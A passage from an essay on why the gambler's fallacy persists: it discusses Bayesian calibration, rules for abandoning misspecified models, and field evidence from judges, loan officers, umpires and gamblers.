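*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that even a careful Bayesian cannot allow in advance for failures like this. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they gave a 30% chance of rain. The theorem covers anyone whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose we pick any endless series of days, deciding whether to include each one before its outcome is known. The forecaster must be certain that the share of those days with rain will match their average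 forecast for those days in the long run.

The proof starts from the forecaster's own expectation that, given what they know at the time, the error in each forecast (the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, minus the forecast) will average zero. Dawid divides the first error on the chosen days by 1, the second by 2, and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41. A standard theorem then implies that the sum settles at a finite value with probability one, which requires the average error to shrink to zero.

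The learner with s = 0.6 gives heads a 40% chance after a head and a 60% chance after a tail. Its forecasts average 50% over all flips, and half the flips are heads, so an overall comparison doesn't reveal the error. But among flips that follow a head, the forecast is 40% and the frequency is 50%. The learner gave this long-run mismatch a probability of zero. Dawid's example is a forecaster with the opposite problem, who treats outcomes as independent when they depend on one another. That forecaster also passes the overall comparison and fails only when someone looks separately at the outcomes that follow a success.

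A learner who gives independence a 1% probability is just as certain of its calibration and turns out to be right, so the certainty is not a mistake in itself. But when the certainty proves unfounded, the learner cannot recalibrate without giving one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Suppose it notices that switches occur half the time when it forecasts 60%, and starts forecasting 50% instead. The 60% already takes account of the whole record, including all the earlier forecasts that failed. Dawid thinks people should nevertheless treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a computer's, and modify or replace them when they fail. He admits that this is "intrinsically incoherent" and that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

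In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane defended the coherent forecaster. He wrote that coherence is a weak requirement, because even someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day can be coherent. A complete prior, however, requires a person to have already decided how they would respond to every possible record. Kadane asked why such a person should change anything when one of those records turns up. He added that no finite record determines what happens in the limit.

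This is a good defence of an ideal forecaster, but no real person has a prior that complete. A shortfall of six standard deviations is therefore a strong sign that the prior someone wrote down omits something they would have included on reflection.

Dawid also wondered whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. A sequence could make any given forecaster miscalibrated if the coin landed heads whenever the forecast for heads was below one half, and tails otherwise. A fair coin's flips don't depend on the forecasts, so this result doesn't prevent a learner from being calibrated about a fair coin.

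More importantly, calibration checks cannot expose a false belief that produces perfect forecasts. Rabin and Vayanos's investor, who expects a new team of managers every year, holds such a belief.

### Whether surprise alone is evidence

George Box argued in 1980, roughly as Dawid does, that scientists should build a Bayesian model, test it against the data, and replace it when it no longer seems to describe reality. Gelman and Shalizi take a similar position. A commentary in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) traces Gelman's version to Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute its own theories. It contrasts this with the standard view of Bayesian modelling as formal induction, and notes that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped.

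Opponents of such checks hold that evidence can only favour one stated hypothesis over another. Their best argument is that improbable data are easy to find. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of 1,000 flips a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a low probability alone is no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. A check must therefore use some feature of the sequence, and people choose the number of switches because they already have in mind a rival hypothesis that predicts a different number. Data that fit a model badly may also still support it if the alternatives fit even worse. If the only rival to s = 0.6 were s = 0.7, a record with 500 switches in 1,000 transitions would multiply the odds in favour of 0.6 by e⁶⁷.

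However, people often notice that a model fits badly before they think of a rival. A learner can see that there are far fewer switches than its models predict before it can explain why, and it can use the direction of the error to guide its search for an explanation. Someone who could only compare hypotheses listed in advance would never learn anything they had not already thought of.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A surprising count is a reason to look for another model, but choosing one requires a comparison. The comparison needs care, because anyone can invent a hypothesis after the fact under which exactly this sequence was certain to occur. Such a hypothesis would make the sequence 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as a fair coin does. The hypothesis of independent flips of a fair coin avoids this problem because it has no adjustable number to fit to the record. Both approaches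 therefore lead to the same change in the case of the gambler's fallacy, as long as the learner may consider a hypothesis that its prior excluded.

### Keeping some probability on every possibility

A learner that had never ruled out independence would not need to bring it back. Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to give no possible event a probability of zero. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

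Reserving a little belief for a single alternative hypothesis barely worsens the learner's predictions. Suppose the learner moves a millionth of its belief from s = 0.6 to independence. If s really is 0.6, its total log-likelihood over all future data falls by at most about a millionth of a nat.

Statisticians who worry about misspecification usually do something similar. Armstrong (2025) reviews the literature in statistics and econometrics and finds that much of it expands the doubtful model until it can be defended as correct. Recent work also suggests that a misspecified learner's beliefs are less secure than Berk's theorem makes them look. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) shows that in a class of estimation problems where the posterior can concentrate on the pseudo-true value, small changes to the prior can prevent this. The coin is a cruder case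 of this sensitivity to the prior. A learner that allows only values from 0.55 to 0.65 settles on 0.55, but if it puts a millionth of its belief on independence, it settles on 0.5.

Dawid finds Cromwell's rule compelling but argues that nobody can follow it completely. Over a continuous range of values, most single values must have probability zero, so he restricts the rule to events that one could not reasonably ignore. Miscalibration is such an event, but every coherent forecaster gives it probability zero. A learner can protect itself against any particular error it can describe, such as wrongly excluding independence, but it can't coherently give a positive probability to its forecasts being miscalibrated in the long run.

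### Dropping a model when a rival fits better

Several economists have modelled learners who can abandon a model without having given its replacement any prior probability. The learner in Ba (2021), *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, acts on one model at a time but updates its beliefs within both that model and a rival by Bayes' rule. It also tracks the Bayes factor, which is the probability that the rival gave to everything observed so far, divided by the probability that the current model gave to it. (If a model has unknown parameters, this probability is an average over its prior.) When the Bayes factor passes a threshold greater than 1, the learner switches to the rival. It switches back only if the same ratio later falls below the inverse of the threshold.

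A full Bayesian would average the two models' predictions instead. Ba thinks this is too demanding, and cites the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that Bayesian reasoning suits only "modest little worlds". For the threshold, Ba mentions 20, which some statisticians recommend as the cutoff for strong evidence.

Researchers' choices of rule reflect the same dispute about surprise. Ba's learner ignores its model's poor fit if the rival model fits equally badly. But in a 2012 model by Pietro Ortoleva, people change their prior after any event they considered sufficiently improbable, and in In-Koo Cho and Kenneth Kasa's work, people test their model directly against the data.

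Ba asks when a model can survive every possible rival, including the truth, in the sense that the learner has some chance of keeping it forever. Two conditions matter:

- The model must be able to lead to a stable self-confirming equilibrium, in which it predicts exactly the outcomes that the learner's own actions produce.
- The prior must have given the parameters that predict so well a probability of at least one divided by the threshold, or 5% when the threshold is 20.

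The second condition arises because early mistakes permanently affect the Bayes factor. If a model started with only 1% of its prior on the parameters that predict perfectly, its average likelihood ends up at 1% of the truth's. The Bayes factor is then 100 in the truth's favor, even though the two now make identical forecasts. When the prior is concentrated enough on the right predictions, the model is fairly safe, since the chance that any single rival's likelihood will ever reach 20 times the truth's is at most one in 20.

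Ba illustrates the first condition with an artist whose sales, apart from noise, equal demand times the sum of effort and talent. The true values are 1 for talent and 2 for demand. An artist who believes their talent is 2 blames disappointing sales on low demand and stops making an effort. At zero effort, a talent of 2 and a demand of 1 predict the same sales as the true values, so the overconfidence can last. An artist who believes their talent is 0 keeps alternating between two levels of effort, finds no value of demand that fits the sales at both, and eventually drops the belief.

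Ba cites the gambler's fallacy as a standard example of misspecification but does not apply the rule to it. The table below applies the rule to learners from earlier models, with a threshold of 20 and the true model as the rival.

| Belief in reversals | Can its forecasts become exactly right? | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| A coin has s = 0.6 | No | The learner drops it after about 150 transitions on average |
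| Kevin He's managers, who hire any first candidate above 0 | No | They drop it after about 820 records on average |
| Rabin's urn of four, with 5% or more on the half-good, half-bad mix of analysts | Yes, for pairs of results | It can survive indefinitely |
| The same urn, with 1% on that mix | Yes, for pairs of results | The learner eventually drops it |

Someone who watches every flip of a coin will eventually give up the belief that s = 0.6 whatever the threshold, because a higher threshold only delays the change. A learner who had changed to independence at a threshold of 20 would have at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever changing back. The rival model doesn't have to be true, since a learner who compared s = 0.6 only with s = 0.59 would change to 0.59 after about 760 transitions on average. This agrees with Ba's more general theorem that if no prior can protect a model against distant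 rivals, the model is also vulnerable to some very close ones.

However, the rival must differ in the right respect. Ba shows that a model can survive much more easily if the learner considers only rivals from a restricted family. So managers who kept revising their estimates of the two pools but never considered a weaker reversal could go on believing in reversals indefinitely.

An earlier version, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, concludes that anyone who wants to change another person's model should propose the alternative before the belief becomes entrenched. This would matter for the learner with the urn, because once it was nearly certain of the half-and-half mix, a rival model judged only on later pairs of results could gain nothing. With the coin, a late proposal would still succeed, because every new flip counts against s = 0.6.

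Considering many rival models at once brings a different risk, which is that the learner may abandon a true model. In *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (2025), Ba describes a learner who starts with the true model and compares it with one rival for each possible outcome. Each rival gives its outcome a probability close to one, so whatever happens first, the learner switches to the rival that predicted it. The learner then takes the action that is best under the new model. All the models make the same predictions for that action, so the learner never discovers its mistake. Ba's survival result still holds if the threshold for switching is larger than the number of rivals.

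A roulette player with dozens of theories about streaks could reject independence by luck in the same way. But the player's bets don't affect the wheel, so a player who kept recording the spins and comparing the theories would eventually return to independence. Ba also shows why it matters that the Bayes factor averages each model's fit over its prior. If the learner instead judged each model by its best-fitting version, a sufficiently flexible rival would eventually pass any threshold, even against the true model.

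### Beliefs that survive because they pay

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Learning under Misspecification*, list the gambler's fallacy among the mistaken views that people hold despite abundant data. The fallacy's persistence with coin flips would be hard to explain if people dropped every model that fitted worse than a rival. But a belief might spread or die out according to how well its holders do, and a belief can fit the data badly without harming them much.

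Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, model selection of this kind. Each generation fits its model to the data left by the generation before, and models that lead to better-paying actions become more common. A few "mutants" then enlarge their model to include possibilities that everyone else rules out. If the larger model does not fit the existing data any better, nothing changes. If it does fit better, the outcome depends mainly on whether the mutants' new actions pay more. (The mutants can also change the majority's behaviour indirectly, by trying actions whose results teach the others something.)

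Small mutations often fail to displace the old belief because, when one action is clearly best under every best-fitting model, a slightly different model leads to the same action and the same payoff. Mutants who drop a whole assumption may act differently, and the old belief then survives only if their new action earns a lower payoff.

Fudenberg and Lanzani's distinction applies well to the bettors who must stake 11 to win 10, though their paper does not analyse bets on reversals. Suppose everyone is certain that s = 0.6 and so loses money by betting on a switch every time. A mutant who allows values between 0.59 and 0.61 settles on 0.59, keeps betting, and does no better than anyone else. A mutant who allows any value of s learns that it is 0.5, stops betting, and saves the money, so the mutant's model spreads. At even money, no bet is better than any other, so selection has no effect on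 the belief.

Selection would also be weak among Kevin He's managers, whose belief in reversals barely lowers the quality of the people they hire.

Which kind of mutation is more common depends on how people respond to evidence they can't explain. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite a 2022 study by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people who met such evidence made small adjustments and typically did not go on to consider the correct model. If gamblers behave the same way, they may weaken their belief in reversals a little but never stop betting.

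*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020) also selects beliefs by their payoffs, but in games against other people. A model is stable against another if, whenever enough people hold it, they earn more on average than those who hold the other. The correct model can fail this test, but only if the people with the wrong model draw inferences from data. A false belief can raise a person's payoff in a game because it changes how they play against others. Bets on coins and roulette wheels have no such opponent, so this gives no reason to expect a belief in reversals to help there. That belief might help in bargaining or competition, but the paper applies its theory to other errors, such as the neglect of correlations.

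### Becoming cautious without a new model

A learner might also respond to a misfit by trusting its models less, without replacing any of them. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes a learner that has a prior over a set of models but fears that the true one is missing, and hedges against this. The fear fades if the models explain past observations well. In the long run, the learner may trust the models, guard against processes that resemble them, or prepare for the worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied. Its behaviour can also cycle.

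Under the theory, how a learner that believes in reversals responds to data depends on how well it can forecast. The investor who expects a new team every year would have no misfit and would keep believing in reversals. The learner who is certain that s = 0.6 has a misfit that keeps growing. If that makes it dissatisfied quickly enough, it will start to hedge against switch rates lower than 0.6. A bettor who stakes 11 to win 10 might then stop betting on switches, even though its posterior would still be entirely on s = 0.6.

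## Evidence from people with long experience

Asylum judges, regular gamblers and baseball umpires have seen hundreds or thousands of outcomes. After that many, an open-minded learner with a perfect memory would have good evidence against at least the stronger forms of the gambler's fallacy. Researchers have found signs of the fallacy in all three groups. But most of the studies record what people did rather than what they believed, and hardly any record what people had seen or remembered, so it is hard to tell why the fallacy lasts.

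### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The largest samples come from people who make yes-or-no decisions at work. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, start from the idea that someone who believes in reversals will expect a weak case after a strong one and will lean towards refusing it. If cases arrive in random order, one approval should then make the next less likely, whatever the merits of the case. They looked for this pattern in three groups:

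- 357 US judges who ruled on asylum claims between 1985 and 2013. Each court assigns claims to its judges at random, and the judges take them in order of arrival.
- 188 Indian loan officers, with about ten years in banking on average, who took part in an experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper. They reviewed real past applications, six at a time, and approved or rejected each one.
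- 127 major-league baseball umpires, between 2008 and 2012. When a batter does not swing, the umpire must call the pitch a strike or a ball according to where it passed. A tracking system measured each pitch, so Chen and colleagues could compare calls on pitches to the same spot.

Counting a strike as a yes, all three groups were less likely to say yes just after saying yes.

| Decisions | Number | Fall in the chance of a yes after a yes |
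|---|---|---|
| All asylum claims | 150,357 | 0.5 points |
| Asylum claims of the same type on the same day, leaving out judges who nearly always decide one way | 23,990 | 3.3 points |
| Loans, when officers earned the same for approving good and bad ones | 1,110 | 8.1 points |
| All called pitches | 1,536,807 | 0.9 points |
| Pitches close to the edge of the strike zone, straight after another call | 151,501 | 3.5 points |

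The estimate for all asylum claims is only marginally significant, and the larger estimate comes from about a sixth of the claims. Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of decisions in that sixth would have gone the other way without the alternation. Longer streaks had larger effects. Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after two grants than after two denials.

In the loan experiment, Cole and colleagues told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool, but 85% of the sessions contained exactly four sound loans and two bad ones. These sessions were a real version of Rabin's urn of six balls. After a sound loan the next file was sound 60% of the time, and after a bad one 80% of the time, so an officer who expected reversals would have been right. Chen and colleagues doubt that the officers worked this out, because the officers with the most to gain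 from it alternated least.

### Practice and pay

Alternation declines with experience. In the sample behind the 3.3-point figure, judges with less than about eight years on the bench were 4.8 points less likely to grant a claim after granting one, while judges who had served longer were 1.6 points less likely. Individual judges also alternated less as their careers went on, so differences between the people in the two groups cannot fully explain the gap. Loan officers alternated about 1.6 points less with each doubling of experience, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The main results do not compare umpires by experience, but umpires one standard deviation more accurate than average alternated about a quarter less.

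This looks like slow learning, which would count against a dogmatic prior. But Chen and colleagues point out that a decision combines what a person expects with what they can see in the case, so someone who sees more, or trusts their own eyes more, relies less on the expectation. Umpires form their expectation before the pitch arrives, yet the previous call shifts their decision by 3.5 points when the pitch is close to the edge and by only 0.2 points when it is obvious. Experienced judges may likewise expect reversals as strongly as new judges do, but be better at reading claims.

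The evidence on pay presents the same difficulty. When the loan officers' earnings depended on accuracy, the alternation disappeared on average. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions, it fell from about 23 points to 5. But officers who spent longer on a file also alternated less, so pay may have reduced alternation by making them examine each application more carefully. Baseball umpires alternated slightly more at the moments that mattered most to the result. A fixed belief in reversals is compatible with all these findings, because practice and pay can change how much a belief affects decisions without changing the belief.

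### Other reasons to alternate

An ordinary case may look weak when it follows an outstanding one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and it requires no belief about sequences. It occurs after the person sees the new case, whereas someone who believes in reversals expects a weak case before seeing it. Researchers cannot tell from records of decisions which of the two happened.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the gambler's fallacy from a contrast effect by testing whether the quality of the previous case still matters after controlling for the decision on it. For judges and loan officers it did not reliably matter, which counts equally against a contrast effect and Rabin and Vayanos's version of the gambler's fallacy, in which a better result leads people to expect a larger reversal. Umpires, however, alternated more after an obvious pitch (1.8 points) than after a close one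 (1.2 points), as either theory would predict.

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence against some other explanations. If umpires were making up for bad calls, they would alternate most after mistakes, but their tendency to alternate was 0.7 percentage points after mistaken calls and 1.8 after correct ones. If judges were following a private quota, the number of claims they had recently granted would matter, but the order would not. Yet compared with two denials, a denial followed by a grant made another grant 3.7 percentage points less likely, while a grant followed by a denial had little effect.

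A quota is more plausible in university admissions. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, analysed 9,323 interviews of applicants to an American business school. The 31 interviewers each saw four or five applicants on a typical working day and scored them from 1 to 5. When an interviewer's average score so far that day was one standard deviation higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 lower. An applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, a standard admissions test, to make up the difference. Of the 18 interviewers with enough interviews to analyse separately, 17 showed the pattern.

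(Gino supplied the data. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data behind joint papers, Simonsohn wrote in September 2023 that there was no indication of tampering, but that the checks were unfinished.)

The interviewers also scored particular qualities, such as communication skills, and earlier scores had no clear effect on these. Simonsohn and Gino take this as evidence against a contrast effect, which should be strongest for specific qualities. They also found that the effect of earlier scores on overall scores grew as the day went on, as one would expect if interviewers were trying to balance each day's scores.

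Interviewers might balance their scores because they think a weaker applicant is due. But Simonsohn and Gino suggest they may instead be applying their long-run target to each day separately, or trying to make their scores look reasonable to whoever reviews them. An interviewer with either motive could know that applicants are independent, and so have no mistaken belief for more interviews to correct.

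### Gamblers

A lottery bet is better evidence of what someone expects, because a lottery draw has no merits to assess. In *Predicting Lotto Numbers*, Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran (2015) followed 25,807 people who played the Danish lotto online over 28 weeks in 2005. Each Saturday the lottery drew 7 balls from 36. These players picked between 8 and 31 numbers and let the lottery agency combine them into tickets. Because every player had an identification number, the researchers could see how each person's bets changed from week to week.

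On average, players placed about 2% fewer bets on a number that had come up the week before than on one that had not, if it had not come up often in the preceding weeks. They bet about 1% more on a number from last week for each additional time it had come up in the five weeks before that. Rabin and Vayanos predict this change from the gambler's fallacy to the hot-hand belief.

The evidence is clearer for averages than for individual players. Suetens and colleagues could analyse 7,323 players separately, and 27.4% of them showed both reactions, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Among the 129 players for whom both estimates were statistically significant, 55% showed both reactions, but chance alone would have produced about 73 players with two significant estimates. More than half of the regular players never changed their bets, so they could not have shown any reaction.

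Two earlier studies of American three-digit lotteries found much larger effects. Bets on a winning number fell after the draw by 36% in Charles Clotfelter and Philip Cook's study and by 18% in Dek Terrell's. Neither study could track individual players, so some of the fall may have come from winners who stopped playing.

In Denmark the reactions were strongest among people who played often and bet heavily. Occasional and light players tended to choose last week's numbers instead of avoiding them. If playing cured the fallacy, frequent players should have shown weaker reactions than occasional ones. However, people who think they can predict the draw are probably keener to play, so the fallacy may have led them to play often, rather than persisting despite their experience. Suetens and colleagues also did not know whether players had looked at past results, which were available on the website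 where they bought their tickets.

Roulette offers a better record of what people saw. Rachel Croson and James Sundali obtained security videotapes of one table in a Nevada casino. Pfeifer (2008) reports in *The Roulette Wheel* that the data cover 18 hours of play, 904 spins and 22,527 bets on single numbers. The casino had no display of past results, so players had to remember them. The biases were small and went in both directions. Of the players whose betting the researchers could classify, about half avoided numbers that had come up often while they were at the table, and the other half favoured them. A shared belief in reversals would not by itself produce this split.

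The tapes do not show how much roulette these people had watched before. At about 50 spins an hour, ignoring the green zeros, the average evidence against a switch probability of 0.6 would reach 1,000 to 1 after about 7 hours. For a switch probability of 0.55, it would take about 27 hours. A tourist might never see that much roulette, but a regular player soon would.

Gamblers who choose their own odds can also change the record they learn from. The Psychologist describes a study in which people who had won three bets in a row won the next with probability 0.67, compared with 0.45 for people without such a streak. Popular Science's *Are ‘Lucky Streaks’ Real?*, apparently on the same study, explains that losing streaks tended to continue because after each loss gamblers on average chose bets that were less likely to win. They may have thought a win was due or wanted to recover their money.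 After six losses they won only 23% of the time.

If these gamblers did expect reversals, their own behaviour made their streaks longer. A tally of their wins and losses would then have been unusually strong evidence against that expectation, at least for someone who ignored the odds. Either they kept no such tally or it did not change their minds.

### Long series in the laboratory

People in Ward Edwards's 1961 experiment drifted towards a hot-hand belief as they watched a very long series of independent outcomes. If they had simply learned that the outcomes were independent, they would have ended up expecting streaks neither to continue nor to reverse. The drift fits better with Rabin and Vayanos's account of how a belief in reversals produces a hot-hand belief. But Edwards's subjects did not know how the series arose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about coins, which people believe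 they understand.

Elena Asparouhova, Michael Hertzel and Michael Lemmon asked people to predict the next step of a random walk. Suetens and colleagues report that, in this study, the estimated chance that a streak would continue fell by 0.9 points for each additional step in a short streak and rose by 1.75 points for each additional step in a long one. People who thought the process was less random were more likely to expect streaks to continue.

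Watching outcomes one at a time may encourage the fallacy. The Harvard Crimson (2008) describes research by Barron, a Harvard Business School professor, comparing people who watch events unfold with people who receive a full description afterwards. According to Barron, someone who has watched a coin land heads five times is more inclined to choose tails next. Both groups have the same evidence, so a Bayesian with a perfect memory would make the same forecast either way. A difference would suggest that attention or memory, rather than the prior, causes the fallacy.

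Participants in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* gave a continuation a 49.2% chance on average, but predicted one only 40.0% of the time. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would lose the fallacy after a few hundred fully remembered flips. Someone who believed it was 49.2% would need about 54,000 flips for the evidence against that belief to reach 1,000 to 1 on average. Nearly all the field studies measure choices, so an apparently strong fallacy in them could rest on a belief so weak that hardly anyone has seen enough data to correct it.

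Averages may also hide a minority with a much stronger belief in the gambler's fallacy, as in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment with Berkeley students. A few hundred remembered flips would be enough to correct the students with the strongest belief, but the experiment did not test whether this happens.

### What these people's records could have taught them

The reversal parameter α can also describe a judge's or an umpire's belief. It is then the amount by which they think a yes is less likely to be right after a yes than after a no. As with a coin, each independent case provides about α²/2 nats of evidence against the belief, even when yes and no are not equally common. A record of n cases therefore provides, on average, evidence of at least 1,000 to 1 against any α above roughly √(13.8/n).

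| People | Average record in the study | Smallest expected reversal with average evidence of 1,000 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 420 claims | 18 points |
| Danish lotto players | 28 weekly draws | 12 points |
| Umpires | 12,100 called pitches | 3.4 points |

These figures assume that people see the true outcomes, remember all of them and give some probability to the outcomes being independent. They leave out any outcomes people saw outside the study period.

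Too little data could explain much of the judges' alternation. Their records in the study would be just long enough to rule out the 20-point reversals implied by the random sequences that people make up, but not the reversals of about 10 points that the Berkeley students expected on average after a single head. Ruling those out would take about 1,400 claims.

The lotto players had less evidence than the table might suggest. Players who expected a reversal of 12 points would think last week's numbers less than half as likely to come up as the others. If they thought those numbers only 2% less likely, in line with the average fall in bets, they would need about 500 years of weekly draws to reach evidence of 1,000 to 1. But bets need not be proportional to beliefs, and a few players with a strong belief could cause a small average fall.

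Judges also lack feedback, because they rarely find out which claims deserved asylum. In their formal model, Chen and colleagues assume that people treat their own earlier decisions as correct. A judge who did this would see too many reversals in the record, some of them caused by the judge's own expectations. An open-minded judge could still lose the belief eventually. Decisions only partly follow expectations, so the record would contain fewer reversals than the judge expected. Each time the judge lowered that expectation, later decisions would alternate less. But the belief would fade more slowly than if the judge learned the true outcomes.

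A lack of evidence is much less likely to explain the umpires' behaviour, unless their belief in reversals is very weak. Players and crowds protest when a call is clearly wrong, and the measured position of each pitch is available after the game. After a called strike, pitchers were slightly more likely to throw another pitch inside the strike zone, so the pitches did not tend to alternate either. An umpire who still expects reversals must therefore have ruled out independence or failed to use the evidence. The second possibility is plausible, since an umpire has to judge each pitch and has no reason to count how often strikes follow strikes. But the calls could also come from a contrast effect, in which case the umpires may have no mistaken expectation.

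Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking umpires to watch recorded games and estimate the chance of a strike before each pitch. They could then show the umpires how often strikes had followed strikes and how often they had followed balls in thousands of earlier pitches, and ask again. Umpires who had forgotten or ignored the evidence should stop expecting reversals, but those with a dogmatic belief should continue to expect them. If only a contrast effect caused the umpires' alternating calls, their forecasts should not favour reversals even before they see these figures.
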